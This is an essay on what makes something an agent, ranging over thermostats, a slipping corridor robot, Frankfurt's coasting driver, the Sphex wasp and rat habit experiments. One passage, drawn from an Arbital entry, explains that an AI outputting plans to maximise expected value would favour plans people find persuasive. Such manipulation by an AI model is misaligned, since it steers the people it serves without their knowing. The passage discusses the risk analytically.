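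Mechanisms are harder to count in a trained network. The Delft drone's controller is one formula with 24 inputs. Bennett treated rules that differ only in the settings of "some small number of parameters" as one mechanism, so the controller might count as one, like the chameleon's. But he also saw no reason why two distinct mechanisms shouldn't share most of their physical parts, so one small network might contain many mechanisms. The phrase "some small number" doesn't settle which description is right.

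Bennett thought the unity condition was necessary but not sufficient. An animal might have many mechanisms for getting food purely by coincidence, and then its having run, swum and climbed for food would be no reason to expect it to dig for food tomorrow. He saw two ways to rule out coincidence. Evolution may have preserved the mechanisms because they got food for the animal's ancestors, in which case it has probably preserved others that do the same. Or the animal may be able to learn which movements get food, and so acquire new mechanisms.

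Either is enough, and Bennett illustrated evolution without learning by imagining "behaviorally frozen" animals with an enormous stock of finely tuned responses. Such an animal would never add a new response, or drop one that stopped producing food and started producing something unpleasant. He was willing to bet that no such animals exist, and thought that a modest number of changes in their surroundings would kill them. But while they survived, their behavior could properly be explained by their goals and what they picked up about their surroundings. He thought the same of frozen creatures made by a designer. For some simpler goal-seekers, he preferred to say only that they "register" things and have goals, not that they "believe" and "want". He thought the ability to learn was part of what justified the stronger words. Bennett's account thus allows goals to an animal that cannot learn,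 but excludes the thermostat even though it corrects errors.

### Dennett's thermostat with eyes and ears

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepted the details of the food-seeking example but did not think that it separated real beliefs from the rest. He replied that what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another may call inflated shorthand for a list of tropisms, or automatic responses. A sceptic could describe even the versatile animal as following a very long list of rules, such as running at a certain smell and climbing at a certain sound. Dennett saw only differences of degree. Bennett had already granted that meeting the unity condition is a matter of degree, but he insisted that some things do not belong on the scale at all, whereas Dennett placed the thermostat at the very bottom of it.

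In *True Believers*, Dennett begins by allowing a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then says this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Someone could attach the same control unit to other equipment and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The most we can attribute to it is the belief that something is too much one way or the other. That belief is about a particular boiler only because the unit is attached to that boiler.

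Dennett then added equipment one piece at a time. He gave the device an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He gave it some geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition increases the role of the device's internal states, because it can now reach the same conclusion from several kinds of evidence and act on it in several ways.

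This control unit could not now run a train, because a train has no counterpart to shivering occupants or fuel dealers. In any one state, the device works properly only in a very specific environment. If someone moves it, its sensors will detect the difference ("it will notice, in effect", as Dennett put it) and switch it to a new state that suits the new surroundings. The simple thermostat would operate in the tank or the train exactly as it had in the house.

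In Dennett's account, a device connected to the world in many ways will respond when its surroundings change. This is something like novelty detection, but it is a consequence of those connections, not a separate test that a system has to pass before it can have beliefs. The words "in effect" matter because the device only has to end up in a different state that works, and it can do so without an alarm for unfamiliar situations or a record of familiar ones.

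No system notices every change. Dennett borrowed Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which imagines a planet just like ours except that what people there call water is chemically different, though it looks and tastes the same. A person moved there overnight wouldn't notice, just as the simple control unit can't tell a room from a tank. But the two worlds must match more closely to fool the person than to fool the unit. Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which one more piece of equipment turns a thermostat into something that truly represents its surroundings.

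His expectation that a well-connected device will notice changes is reasonable for the device he describes, because everything it senses can affect what it does. The expectation is less safe for a trained policy. The robot arm's camera gave it a much richer connection to the world than a thermometer would, but its policy still did not account for the hidden load.

### Whether correcting errors is enough

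A thermostat's behaviour is purposeful by the 1943 definition. If we called everything that is purposeful in that sense an agent, the float valve that refills a toilet cistern would be one too.

A better reason to think that error correction is not enough for agency is that a thermostat that held a room to within a thousandth of a degree would be no more of an agent than an ordinary one. Adding more independent feedback loops doesn't help either, since a hotel with 300 thermostats just has 300 copies of one rule. If Yin is right that organisms are collections of feedback systems, their agency must depend a good deal on how those systems work together.

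Bennett and Dennett both give weight to having many ways to find out about a situation and many ways to bring about the same result. By that standard, the Delft drone's controller is a better candidate than the thermostat. It gets the drone through the gates from many combinations of position, speed and tilt, although it has no set point and makes no explicit comparison. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point, but it can only open or close a switch in response.

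## A plan carried out without looking

The thermostat and the drone's controller both measure the situation again after they act. A system that executes a plan open-loop carries out a fixed sequence of actions without taking any measurements in between, as a music box plays its tune.

### Four cells to the right

A robot stands in a corridor divided into cells. Its target is four cells to the right, and the corridor continues past the target. Each time the robot receives the command "right", it moves one cell to the right with probability 0.8. Otherwise its wheels slip and it stays put.

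A blind plan fixes in advance some number n of "right" commands, after which the robot stops. The robot ends on the target only if exactly four of the n commands succeed, which has probability

P(n) = C(n, 4) × 0.8⁴ × 0.2ⁿ⁻⁴

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose which four succeed. With four commands, all of them have to work, and the probability is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With five commands, exactly one has to fail. The failure can come in any of five places and has a probability of 0.2, so the earlier figure gets multiplied by 5 × 0.2, which is 1, and the answer is 0.41 again. A sixth command lowers it to 0.25, because the robot now usually runs past the target. No blind plan does better than 0.41.

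Now suppose the robot has a sensor that reads its position, and a policy with two clauses. It goes right when it is left of cell four and stops when it is on cell four, so it can't overshoot. It fails to arrive within eight commands only if at least five of them slip, which happens about once in a hundred runs.

| Robot | Stops short | Ends on target | Runs past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, four commands | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
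| Blind, five commands | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Reads position, up to five commands | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Reads position, up to eight commands | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

When both robots are limited to five commands, reading the position raises the chance of success from 0.41 to 0.74. This gain comes entirely from runs in which all five commands would have worked, because the blind robot then drives one cell too far, while the other has already stopped. The rest of the overall improvement comes from allowing more commands, which a blind robot can't safely use.

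Whoever writes the blind plan also has to know how slippery the floor is. If the floor gets wet and each command's chance of success falls to 0.5, the five-command plan works in 16% of runs. The policy takes longer, but it gets the robot to the target within sixteen commands 99% of the time, although nothing in it refers to the floor.

An observer who takes the intentional stance and assumes the blind robot has the goal of reaching the target will be wrong about where it ends up in most runs. Predicting that it will try to go right five times is much more accurate and doesn't involve a goal. If the observer assumes the robot with the sensor has that goal, they can predict where it ends up on both dry and wet floors, even if somebody picks it up halfway and puts it back at the start.

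But suppose somebody moves the target from cell four to cell five. The policy depends on position in the corridor, so the robot still stops on cell four and does not detect that the target has moved. The blind five-command plan now does better, because it carries the robot to cell five in a third of runs. That success is luck, which is a reason not to judge agency by success alone. The observer should have attributed the goal of reaching cell four, which looked the same as the goal of reaching the target until the target moved.

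A policy that instead read the distance to the target would follow the target to its new cell. It would do so without detecting that anything had moved, like the policy that takes a fifth step to reach the mouse's bar.

### Feedback as the mark of an agent

Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment, has argued that this kind of feedback is central to what an agent is. He suggests that an agent is a device that creates a feedback loop between itself and the world. Its actions depend on the consequences of its earlier actions, and they move the whole situation towards some target state in a wide variety of surroundings.

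Flint's contrasting case is a driverless car that travels between two precisely known places along a precisely known route. Its engineers could program every turn in advance, and Flint calls such a system non-adaptive. Once there are other cars on the road in unknown positions, the car needs sensors and has to change its behaviour according to what they detect. Even a car that simply edges left whenever another vehicle comes too close on the right is adaptive in Flint's sense, and so is a thermostat.

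More elaborate cars simulate many plans for the next few seconds, choose one, start to carry it out, then look again and repeat the search. Flint regards this as adaptation on two levels, because the search homes in on a good plan while the car homes in on its destination. He doesn't think agency-like behaviour always needs the inner search. As far as anyone knows, a tree runs no search, but it grows less where it is shaded, replaces lost limbs and shifts its roots when the water moves.

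The argument against the blind plan is persuasive, and it explains why the corridor policy seems a better candidate for agency. It doesn't show that feedback is enough for agency, since a thermostat would then count as an agent. It also doesn't support requiring an agent to monitor outcomes, because neither the car that edges left nor the corridor policy has an expectation to compare with the result.

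The pre-programmed car also raises a difficulty. If the wheels never slipped, four blind commands would bring the corridor robot to its target every time, and the policy that uses the sensor would make the same four moves. Anyone who still thinks only the robot with the sensor is an agent must be relying on what it would have done if something had gone wrong. Flint's phrase about a wide variety of surroundings already implies this.

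Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online reference work, divides the loop into parts. A standard agent does five things:

1. It observes the world.
2. It uses its observations to build a model.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions or policies.
4. It chooses among them by how good the consequences would be.
5. It carries out its choice.

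Afterwards, it observes the actual results, updates its model and considers new policies. Yudkowsky put this last part in brackets, but it makes a large difference in the corridor. A robot could look once, allow for slipping wheels, compare the blind plans, choose the one with five commands and carry it out with its sensor switched off. It would have done all five things but still miss the target in 59% of runs.

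An "advanced nonagent" is a cognitively powerful program that does some but not all of the five. One example is an oracle that writes plans for people to carry out, such as a plan for saving as many lives as possible. An ordinary agent whose only action was to output a plan π₀ would pick the one with the highest expected value, E[U | do(π₀)], where U measures how good the outcome is. It would therefore have a reason to prefer plans that people will find persuasive. The oracle instead maximises E[U | do(π₀), people obey the plan]. Because this assumes that people will comply, the oracle has no reason to persuade them.

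The blind executor is at the other extreme, since it only carries out its plan. The corridor policy observes and acts, with a fixed rule in place of a model, a forecast and a choice. One can read a rule that simple and see that the policy does nothing else, but this is harder with a large trained policy. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that nobody designed to forecast anything, but whose training rewarded success so heavily that the best policies were ones that modelled consequences internally. It would be true that this system "only executes a policy", but that description wouldn't show which of the five things it does.

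### Movements too fast to correct

If acting required correcting oneself along the way, some human movements might not count as actions. A signal from the eye or the arm takes time to reach the brain and change what the muscles are doing, and a quick movement may be over by then.

Desmurget and Grafton, in *Feedback or Feedforward Control*, review more than a century of dispute about this. In 1968 Keele and Posner had people point at targets, sometimes with the hand visible and sometimes not. Seeing the hand made no difference to the accuracy of movements lasting 190 milliseconds, but it helped with those lasting 260. Later experiments lowered the estimated delay for vision to 135 milliseconds or less. Most estimates of the delay for sensing limb position are between 70 and 150 milliseconds. Even in 70 milliseconds, the hand can travel a few centimetres, so a correction would be out of date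 when it arrived.

These delays supported the idea of a motor program, a set of commands that the brain prepares in advance and then runs to the end. Many researchers came to think of reaching as a blind movement towards the target, followed by small corrections once the hand had slowed down. On this view, the blind movement resembles the five-command plan.

Later experiments made that view hard to defend. Prablanc and colleagues asked people to point quickly at a target without being able to see their hand. In half the trials, they shifted the target slightly (2 centimetres for a 30-centimetre reach) while the person's eyes were jumping towards it. Vision is suppressed during such jumps, so the participants didn't notice the shift, but their hands still moved smoothly to the new position. Other researchers found that when a movement started in the wrong direction, people corrected it within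 45 milliseconds, too soon for any signal from the arm to have played a part.

Desmurget and Grafton explain this by a loop inside the brain. The brain keeps a copy of the command it has sent to the muscles and combines it with the sensory feedback received so far to estimate where the hand is and where it is going. It can then compare that estimate with the target without waiting for more feedback. In one experiment, a patient who could neither feel nor see her arm still redirected her reach when the target shifted. Her corrections were less accurate than other people's, so the senses normally contribute too.

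A copy of its commands would not have let the blind robot correct for slips. A robot that remembers sending three "right" commands can estimate that it has moved 2.4 cells on average, but it cannot tell from the commands which of them slipped. The copy does let a robot change course when the target moves or the command itself was wrong.

So quick reaches are weaker evidence for blind action than they once seemed, and other animals provide better examples. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a frog's strike at a fly, like the snake's strike, as too fast to correct. They still counted such strikes as purposeful because, they argued, signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the frog gets them before it strikes. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, calls such cases "point-and-shoot" and counts them as actions.

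Kelley's theory explains how an agent can control an action without correcting it along the way. For a movement to be controlled, the agent must aim at it, its success must not be an accident, and the aim must help explain the success. A success can be non-accidental in two ways. It may be robust, meaning it would still have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different, or it may be sensitive to the aim, meaning that if the agent had aimed at something else, that would have happened instead.

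Kelley illustrates this with two basketball players taking free throws. One can score when tired, in cold air, or outdoors. The other can score in several ways, off the backboard or off the front of the rim, but only in very precise conditions. Both have a good deal of control over the shot, though neither can change the ball's path after releasing it.

This standard seems to give the right result for the blind corridor plan. The plan has little robustness, but a robot that chose it would have some sensitivity to its aim, since it would have chosen seven commands if its target had been six cells away. If the robot only carries out a list that somebody else wrote, the sensitivity belongs to whoever wrote the list.

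### The coasting driver

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt asks what distinguishes the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. He argued that the difference is whether the agent guides the movements while they are going on. He rejected the usual answer, which was that actions have the right kind of mental cause, such as an intention.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Frankfurt's definition and defends the general approach. On this definition, behaviour is purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that make up for interference, and when whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. The corridor policy meets both conditions. A slippery floor explains why the robot is still on cell two, and the policy explains why it tries again. The five-command plan includes an extra command to allow for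 a slip, but the robot carries out that command whether or not it has slipped.

The adjustments need never happen. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The car's movement is still under his guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this form of control passive and thinks it has to be, because if controlling something were itself an action, explaining action by control would be explaining action by action.

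This standard may look low, and Frankfurt wanted simple animals to be able to meet it. In a passage presented in Butterfill's *Lecture 14*, Frankfurt points out that a spider, like a person, can move its legs or have them moved by something else. This contrast is the same in spiders and people, so it can't depend on faculties that spiders lack.

But not all purposive movement is action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and Carter reports Frankfurt's view that this is purposive but not guided by the person, since a mechanism in the body makes the adjustment. So the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* list two problems for the theory, which are what guidance is and when it can be attributed to an agent.

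For machines, attribution is the more serious problem. We can distinguish what a person guides from what the person's pupil reflex guides, but the corridor robot has only the mechanism. Kelley conjectures that guidance is the agent's own when one of the agent's aims directs it, but says it is unclear whether something like a heating system has aims, or whether any aims it has belong to the person who built it. It is therefore easier to show that the blind robot fails Frankfurt's test than to show that the other robot passes it.

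### Monitoring, or only the capacity to step in

A coasting driver who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction must be keeping track of them, so I think the example doesn't quite show that agency requires only the capacity to step in.

He never corrects them. If he fell asleep, the car might roll down the hill in the same way, but he would no longer be ready to intervene, because he wouldn't notice if he needed to. Frankfurt's kind of readiness requires ongoing monitoring, even if it never leads to an intervention.

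But requiring an agent to monitor the outcome itself would be too strong. Stout's *Ballistic Action* (2018) cites Donald Davidson's example of someone who intentionally makes ten legible carbon copies without knowing that he is doing so. He presses hard on the top sheet but can't see the bottom one, so he isn't monitoring the tenth copy as he writes. He could still look at it afterwards and press harder on a fresh set if it was too faint. The blind robot can't check even afterwards, because it has no way to find out where it is when its five commands are finished.

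The capacity to step in is puzzling because it can make a difference between two systems that behave identically. Suppose one robot carries out five "right" commands blindly, and another follows the same list but has a sensor that halts it on the target, cell four. In about a third of runs, one of the first four commands slips and the robot reaches the target only on the fifth. The sensor doesn't cut the list short in those runs, so both robots make the same moves and end in the same place. On Frankfurt's view, only the movement of the robot with the sensor was under guidance.

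Kelley argues that what a thing did is hard to separate from what it would have done, though some people will object that the first can't depend on the second. Saying that an aim explains a success already implies something about what would have happened otherwise, and many philosophers think the same is true of claims about causes.

A harder case for Frankfurt comes from his own 1969 argument that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this is incompatible with the guidance account. Suppose a saboteur is ready to lock the controls the moment the coasting driver reaches for them. The saboteur never has to act, and the driver remains attentive and prepared to intervene. But he could no longer do so effectively, so he seems to have stopped guiding the car, although nothing about him has changed.

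Kelley considers a similar case, in which someone raises an arm while a hidden intervener is ready to thwart any slightly different attempt. Kelley asks what would happen if the intervener were not there. The person would then succeed in many slightly different circumstances, so the control is deficient but not absent. The same reasoning applies to the driver, who still has the eyes, the skill and the readiness to steer. It does not apply to the blind robot, because there is no saboteur to remove, and a robot without a sensor would be just as unable to correct its course in an empty corridor.

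Whether a system can step in also always depends on the disturbance. The policy that reads the robot's position can correct for slipping wheels, a wet floor or a push back towards the start. It can't correct for a target that has moved, because the move doesn't change any of its readings.

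## A digger wasp and a lever-pressing rat: routines tested by changing the world

Moving the corridor robot's target by one cell showed that its policy headed for a fixed place, regardless of what was there. Biologists and psychologists use the same method on animals. They wait until an animal has settled into a routine, change one thing in its environment, and see whether the routine changes. Philosophers know the method mainly from an anecdote about a wasp.

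A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and carries it to her burrow as food for her young. She puts it down at the entrance, goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The engineer and science writer Dean Wooldridge told this story in 1963 and reported forty repeats on one occasion.

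*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced how the anecdote spread. Wooldridge thought a computer scientist would find the wasp's behaviour familiar because it resembled a set of stored subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that seems intelligent. Dennett quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973 as an example of explaining behaviour by a mechanism rather than by beliefs or desires. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to illustrate a fear about free will, which is that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

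A rule with three clauses would produce the loop:

1. On reaching the entrance with the cricket, put it down and go inside.
2. On coming out and finding the cricket at the entrance, drag it in.
3. On coming out and not finding it there, look for it and bring it back to the entrance.

Moving the cricket triggers the third clause, which leads back to the first. A wasp that followed this rule would have state feedback and would correct for the experimenter's interference every time. But the rule keeps no record that she inspected the burrow a minute ago. Forty repeats would therefore be evidence that she remembers her recent actions poorly or fails to use that memory, not that she is insensitive to results.

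### What the retellings left out

The French naturalist Henri Fabre devised the test and published it in 1879. He reported forty repeats with one wasp, and the others he tried in that colony were just as stubborn. In a second colony some distance away, a wasp seized her cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three trials, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. In a third place, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the cleverer wasps were a minority. As Keijzer points out, he gave no reason for this, but it suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour.

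Wooldridge probably got the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Their paragraph also reports that George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with an American *Sphex*, which eventually took her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out this result. He also left out Fabre's name, so his readers couldn't easily check the story.

Keijzer collected the later tests, some of them on related wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers.

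| Observer | Wasps | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, first colony | Kept repeating the visit, in one case forty times |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, second colony | Broke the routine, the first wasp after two or three trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Broke the routine after four to seven visits |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Broke the routine after up to twenty visits |
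| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Broke the routine after three or four visits at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine |

Brockmann's study is the most careful of these. She put the prey in fifteen places around the entrance, in random order and up to eight centimetres away. Of the nine wasps not counted in the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four failed to finish for other reasons. So Wooldridge's story is true of many wasps, but he was wrong to present it as true of all of them.

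Breaking the routine doesn't seem to involve lasting learning, at least in the Peckhams' wasp. On the first two days she went in alone four times before taking the grasshopper in with her, and on the last day she did so seven times. If she had learned from the earlier days, the number should have fallen.

Repeating the visit may also be less foolish than it looks. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round so they can come out head first and grab the prey, and a wasp that skipped it would need another way to get into position. Parasites are common around the burrows, so a wasp that has been away from the entrance would have a reason to check again. Brockmann thought repeated visits were almost certainly a response to prey that can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. An observer who takes the intentional stance without knowing any of this will call the wasp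 irrational too soon.

Other inspections by digger wasps do guide what they do next. *Ammophila adriaansei*, the same species that can take twenty visits to get out of the loop, looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before restocking it. Baerends and his wife made plaster nests in which they could change the number of caterpillars. They found that the wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to the size of her larva and the amount left over, and that a single visit affected her behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next.

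Keijzer gives two explanations for why people keep telling the wasp story. The first is that it suits both people who think animals lack real minds and people who think human minds are mechanisms too. The second is that it may trigger an automatic human tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents. Barrett and Johnson found in 2003 that moving shapes that normally look alive no longer did so to people who could start the display themselves. The experimenter in the wasp story has similar control. Nobody has tested this second explanation on the story itself, but if it is right, people who can set a machine's inputs at will should be wary of their impression that it isn't an agent.

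### Making the food unpleasant

The cricket test changes an object's location. Psychologists who study rats found a way to change only how much something is worth to the animal.

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing the lever produces it. Or the food may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. As long as the rat likes the food, it will press in either case.

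Adams and Dickinson separated these possibilities in 1981 with a method called outcome devaluation. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then taught the rats an aversion to one of the foods, away from the lever. Experimenters usually do this by injecting a rat with lithium chloride after it has eaten, which makes it ill. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food came. Those that had learned to dislike the food they used to work for pressed significantly less than those that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so the difference must have come from a connection between the lever and a particular food.

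The final test works only if the lever delivers no food. If it still delivered the food, a rat could press it, get something nasty and press less afterwards, even if it had never connected the lever with that food before. Without food, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing has become a bad idea. To press less, it has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

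In an experiment reported in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their sugar pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats when no pellets came. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others. Their pressing would have been classed as a habit if tested only without food, and would have looked like a choice if tested only with it.

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After the food became aversive, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. The second group's pressing had become a habit, in the sense that it no longer depended on whether they wanted the food.

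Researchers can also lower the value of food by letting an animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour it had learned to work for or a different one before a test without food. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

### Food that comes anyway

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on wanting the result. Another procedure, contingency degradation, tests whether it depends on the action still making a difference to the result. One can write that difference as

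ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a pellet arrives in 10% of the seconds in which a rat presses and in none of the others. Then ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that one arrives in 10% of all seconds whether or not the rat presses, ΔP falls to zero. But food still follows a press as often as before. If the rat's pressing depended only on how often food followed it, the rat would keep pressing. A rat that had registered that pressing no longer mattered could stop and save the effort.

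In *Bidirectional coordination of actions and habits by TrkB in mice*, mice first earned pellets by poking their noses into a hole. The next day, pellets arrived at the same rate regardless of what the mice did. The researchers counted a mouse as goal-directed if it poked less, and took unchanged poking as a sign of habit. But free food might simply make animals less keen to work, so *Controlling one's world* used two juices. Marmosets learned a different action for each juice, and then received free juice of either the kind they were earning or the other kind. They counted as goal-directed if they worked less when the free juice was the kind they were earning.

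Food keeps arriving during contingency degradation tests, so an animal that presses less may be learning from new experience during the test. This makes the results harder to interpret than those of devaluation tests run without food. But contingency degradation tests whether the animal registers that its own pressing produces the food. In a devaluation test, an animal that doesn't register this could still stop pressing for bad food merely because it associates the lever with the food.

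The two tests roughly correspond to desire and belief. In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language Within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) examined the arguments of Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin for describing animals in these terms. Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that explaining an animal's action this way requires experimental evidence that the action depends on both a desire and a belief about its effects.

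This standard is stricter than Dennett's. Before anyone tampers with the food, "it wants the food" predicts lever pressing equally well in both of Adams's groups, so Dennett has no reason to treat them differently. Heyes and Dickinson would say that it explains only the first group's pressing. Once the food is bad, the attribution makes wrong predictions about the second group, so the two standards agree.

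### How much practice makes a habit?

The evidence for the effect of extra training is mixed, especially in humans. Textbook accounts often treat the effect as settled, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls it a repeatedly replicated finding in animals and humans.

Even in rats, whether pressing becomes routine depends on more than the number of presses. Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that heavily trained rats still responded to devaluation if they had been able to choose between two levers that gave different foods. Rats with a single lever and about as much experience of both foods did not. Dickinson's explanation is that an animal pressing steadily at a single lever hardly ever experiences not pressing and getting no food. It therefore loses its evidence about P(food | no press) in the formula above and can't tell that pressing matters.

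Lever-pressing becomes habitual quickly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the experimenters began each trial by sliding the lever into the cage. The rats responded to devaluation after one session but no longer did when tested again after six. The 44 rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* worked for alcohol through at least 100 sessions, and as a group they still pressed less after drinking their fill, although some had become less sensitive to devaluation over time and others more sensitive.

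Much of the evidence that extra training produces habits in humans came from one experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. People pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits by extra training, including attempts to repeat this experiment. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other teams have also failed to repeat it.

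In both teams' experiments, most people kept pressing for the snack they were assumed to no longer want, whether they had trained for one day or three. The teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, thought that a higher total would look good, or stopped eating before they were full.

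To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. After training, one of the two outcomes began to mean losing money, which nobody has an obvious reason to want. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day, and most people stopped pressing for the loss. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two earlier teams' data and found more habit-like pressing where the snack had lost less of its appeal.

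Dennett's advice about failed predictions seems sounder here than in Stich's lemonade stand example. Researchers seem to have been wrong about what many of their human participants wanted or knew. The participants kept working for food they had supposedly stopped wanting, and the researchers concluded that they were no longer acting on a desire. It is harder to doubt that conclusion for a rat with an aversion to sugar pellets, because the rat has no reason to stockpile them or impress the experimenter.

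Contingency degradation tests also haven't shown that practice alone turns human actions into habits. In three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people who had trained for three days reduced their key pressing as much as less-trained people when pressing began to make a reward less likely.

People seem to fall back on habits when they have to hurry. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people responded habitually when forced to answer quickly and according to their goals when they had longer. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that two ways of testing for habits under time pressure gave different results, and there is no agreed amount of practice that makes a habit.

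### Planning and stored values

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of the difference between habitual and goal-directed control. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, as quoted in the AI safety forum essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, describes habits as controlled by "antecedent stimuli" and goal-directed behaviour as controlled by its consequences. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* summarises the usual theory, which identifies goal-directed control with "model-based" choice, where the animal works out the results of its options from a model of what leads to what. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, likewise defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions.

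On this theory, habit is "model-free". The animal stores a value for each action in each situation, based on the reward that followed it in the past, and tends to choose the action with the highest value. The stored value doesn't specify what the reward was.

That would explain why habits survive devaluation. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates an animal that earns a pellet worth 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. After the pellet has been paired with poison, it is worth −1. A planner that works through the steps from lever to pellet finds the −1 and avoids the lever. But the stored value of pressing stays positive until the animal presses and gets a bad pellet.

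Researchers try to distinguish the two kinds of control in humans with a two-stage choice task. In the version in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a participant picks one of two colours and then one of two shapes. Each colour leads to its own pair of shapes 75% of the time and to the other colour's pair the rest of the time. Only one of the four shapes is likely to be rewarded at any moment.

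Suppose that blue usually leads to the circle and the square, and orange to the star and the triangle. A participant picks blue, gets the star and the triangle by a rare chance, picks the star and wins. Someone who relies on stored values will tend to pick blue again, because blue came before a win. Someone who plans will switch to orange, which is the more reliable way to reach the star. If the star pays 80% of the time and the best shape in the other pair pays 20%, then

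value of orange = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

value of blue = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

The two strategies recommend different colours only after a rare transition.

| Previous trial | With stored values | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, won | Same colour | Same colour |
| Usual pair, lost | Other colour | Other colour |
| Rare pair, won | Same colour | Other colour |
| Rare pair, lost | Other colour | Same colour |

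These are tendencies, since one win or loss rarely outweighs all the earlier ones. Over many trials, researchers can estimate how much of a person's choices each strategy explains.

It is less clear that the task measures habit, since someone who switches colours after every loss is hardly stuck in a routine. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the instructions, and that researchers dispute whether model-free choices are habits. Several studies found that people who are insensitive to devaluation also plan less in the two-stage task, which supports using it as a measure of planning.

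Model-free learners monitor outcomes, in the sense used here. They compare the reward they received with the reward they expected, and any mismatch changes the stored value. But they don't foresee the particular result of an action. Outcome monitoring and planning are therefore separate abilities, and an animal could detect every error in its expectations and still press a lever for food it no longer wants.

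### Tomasello's tiers

The psychologist Michael Tomasello included both feedback and planning in his account of agency in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He wrote that what distinguishes agents is "feedback control organization in which the individual directs its behavior toward goals", in a passage that emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* quotes. He added that the individual controls this process by making informed decisions and monitoring its own behaviour.

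*An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024) restates the theory as a stack of control systems. An animal with just the lowest tier, such as a lizard, pursues a goal but decides only whether to act. Early mammals, represented by squirrels, added an executive tier that lets an animal imagine several actions and their likely results, choose one, and hold back the others. Great apes added a tier that monitors the executive one, so a chimpanzee can reconsider a decision when it gets new information. Humans also pursue goals jointly and hold one another to shared norms.

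According to this account, children go through the same stages. Eight-month-old babies will pull a cloth off a hidden toy. If they find it under one cloth several times and then watch someone hide it under another, they often go back to the first cloth. They don't reliably avoid this mistake until around 11 months. Tomasello thinks younger babies act on an opportunity to get the toy without comparing the two cloths. Their mistake looks much like a habit, but he still classes them as agents with goals.

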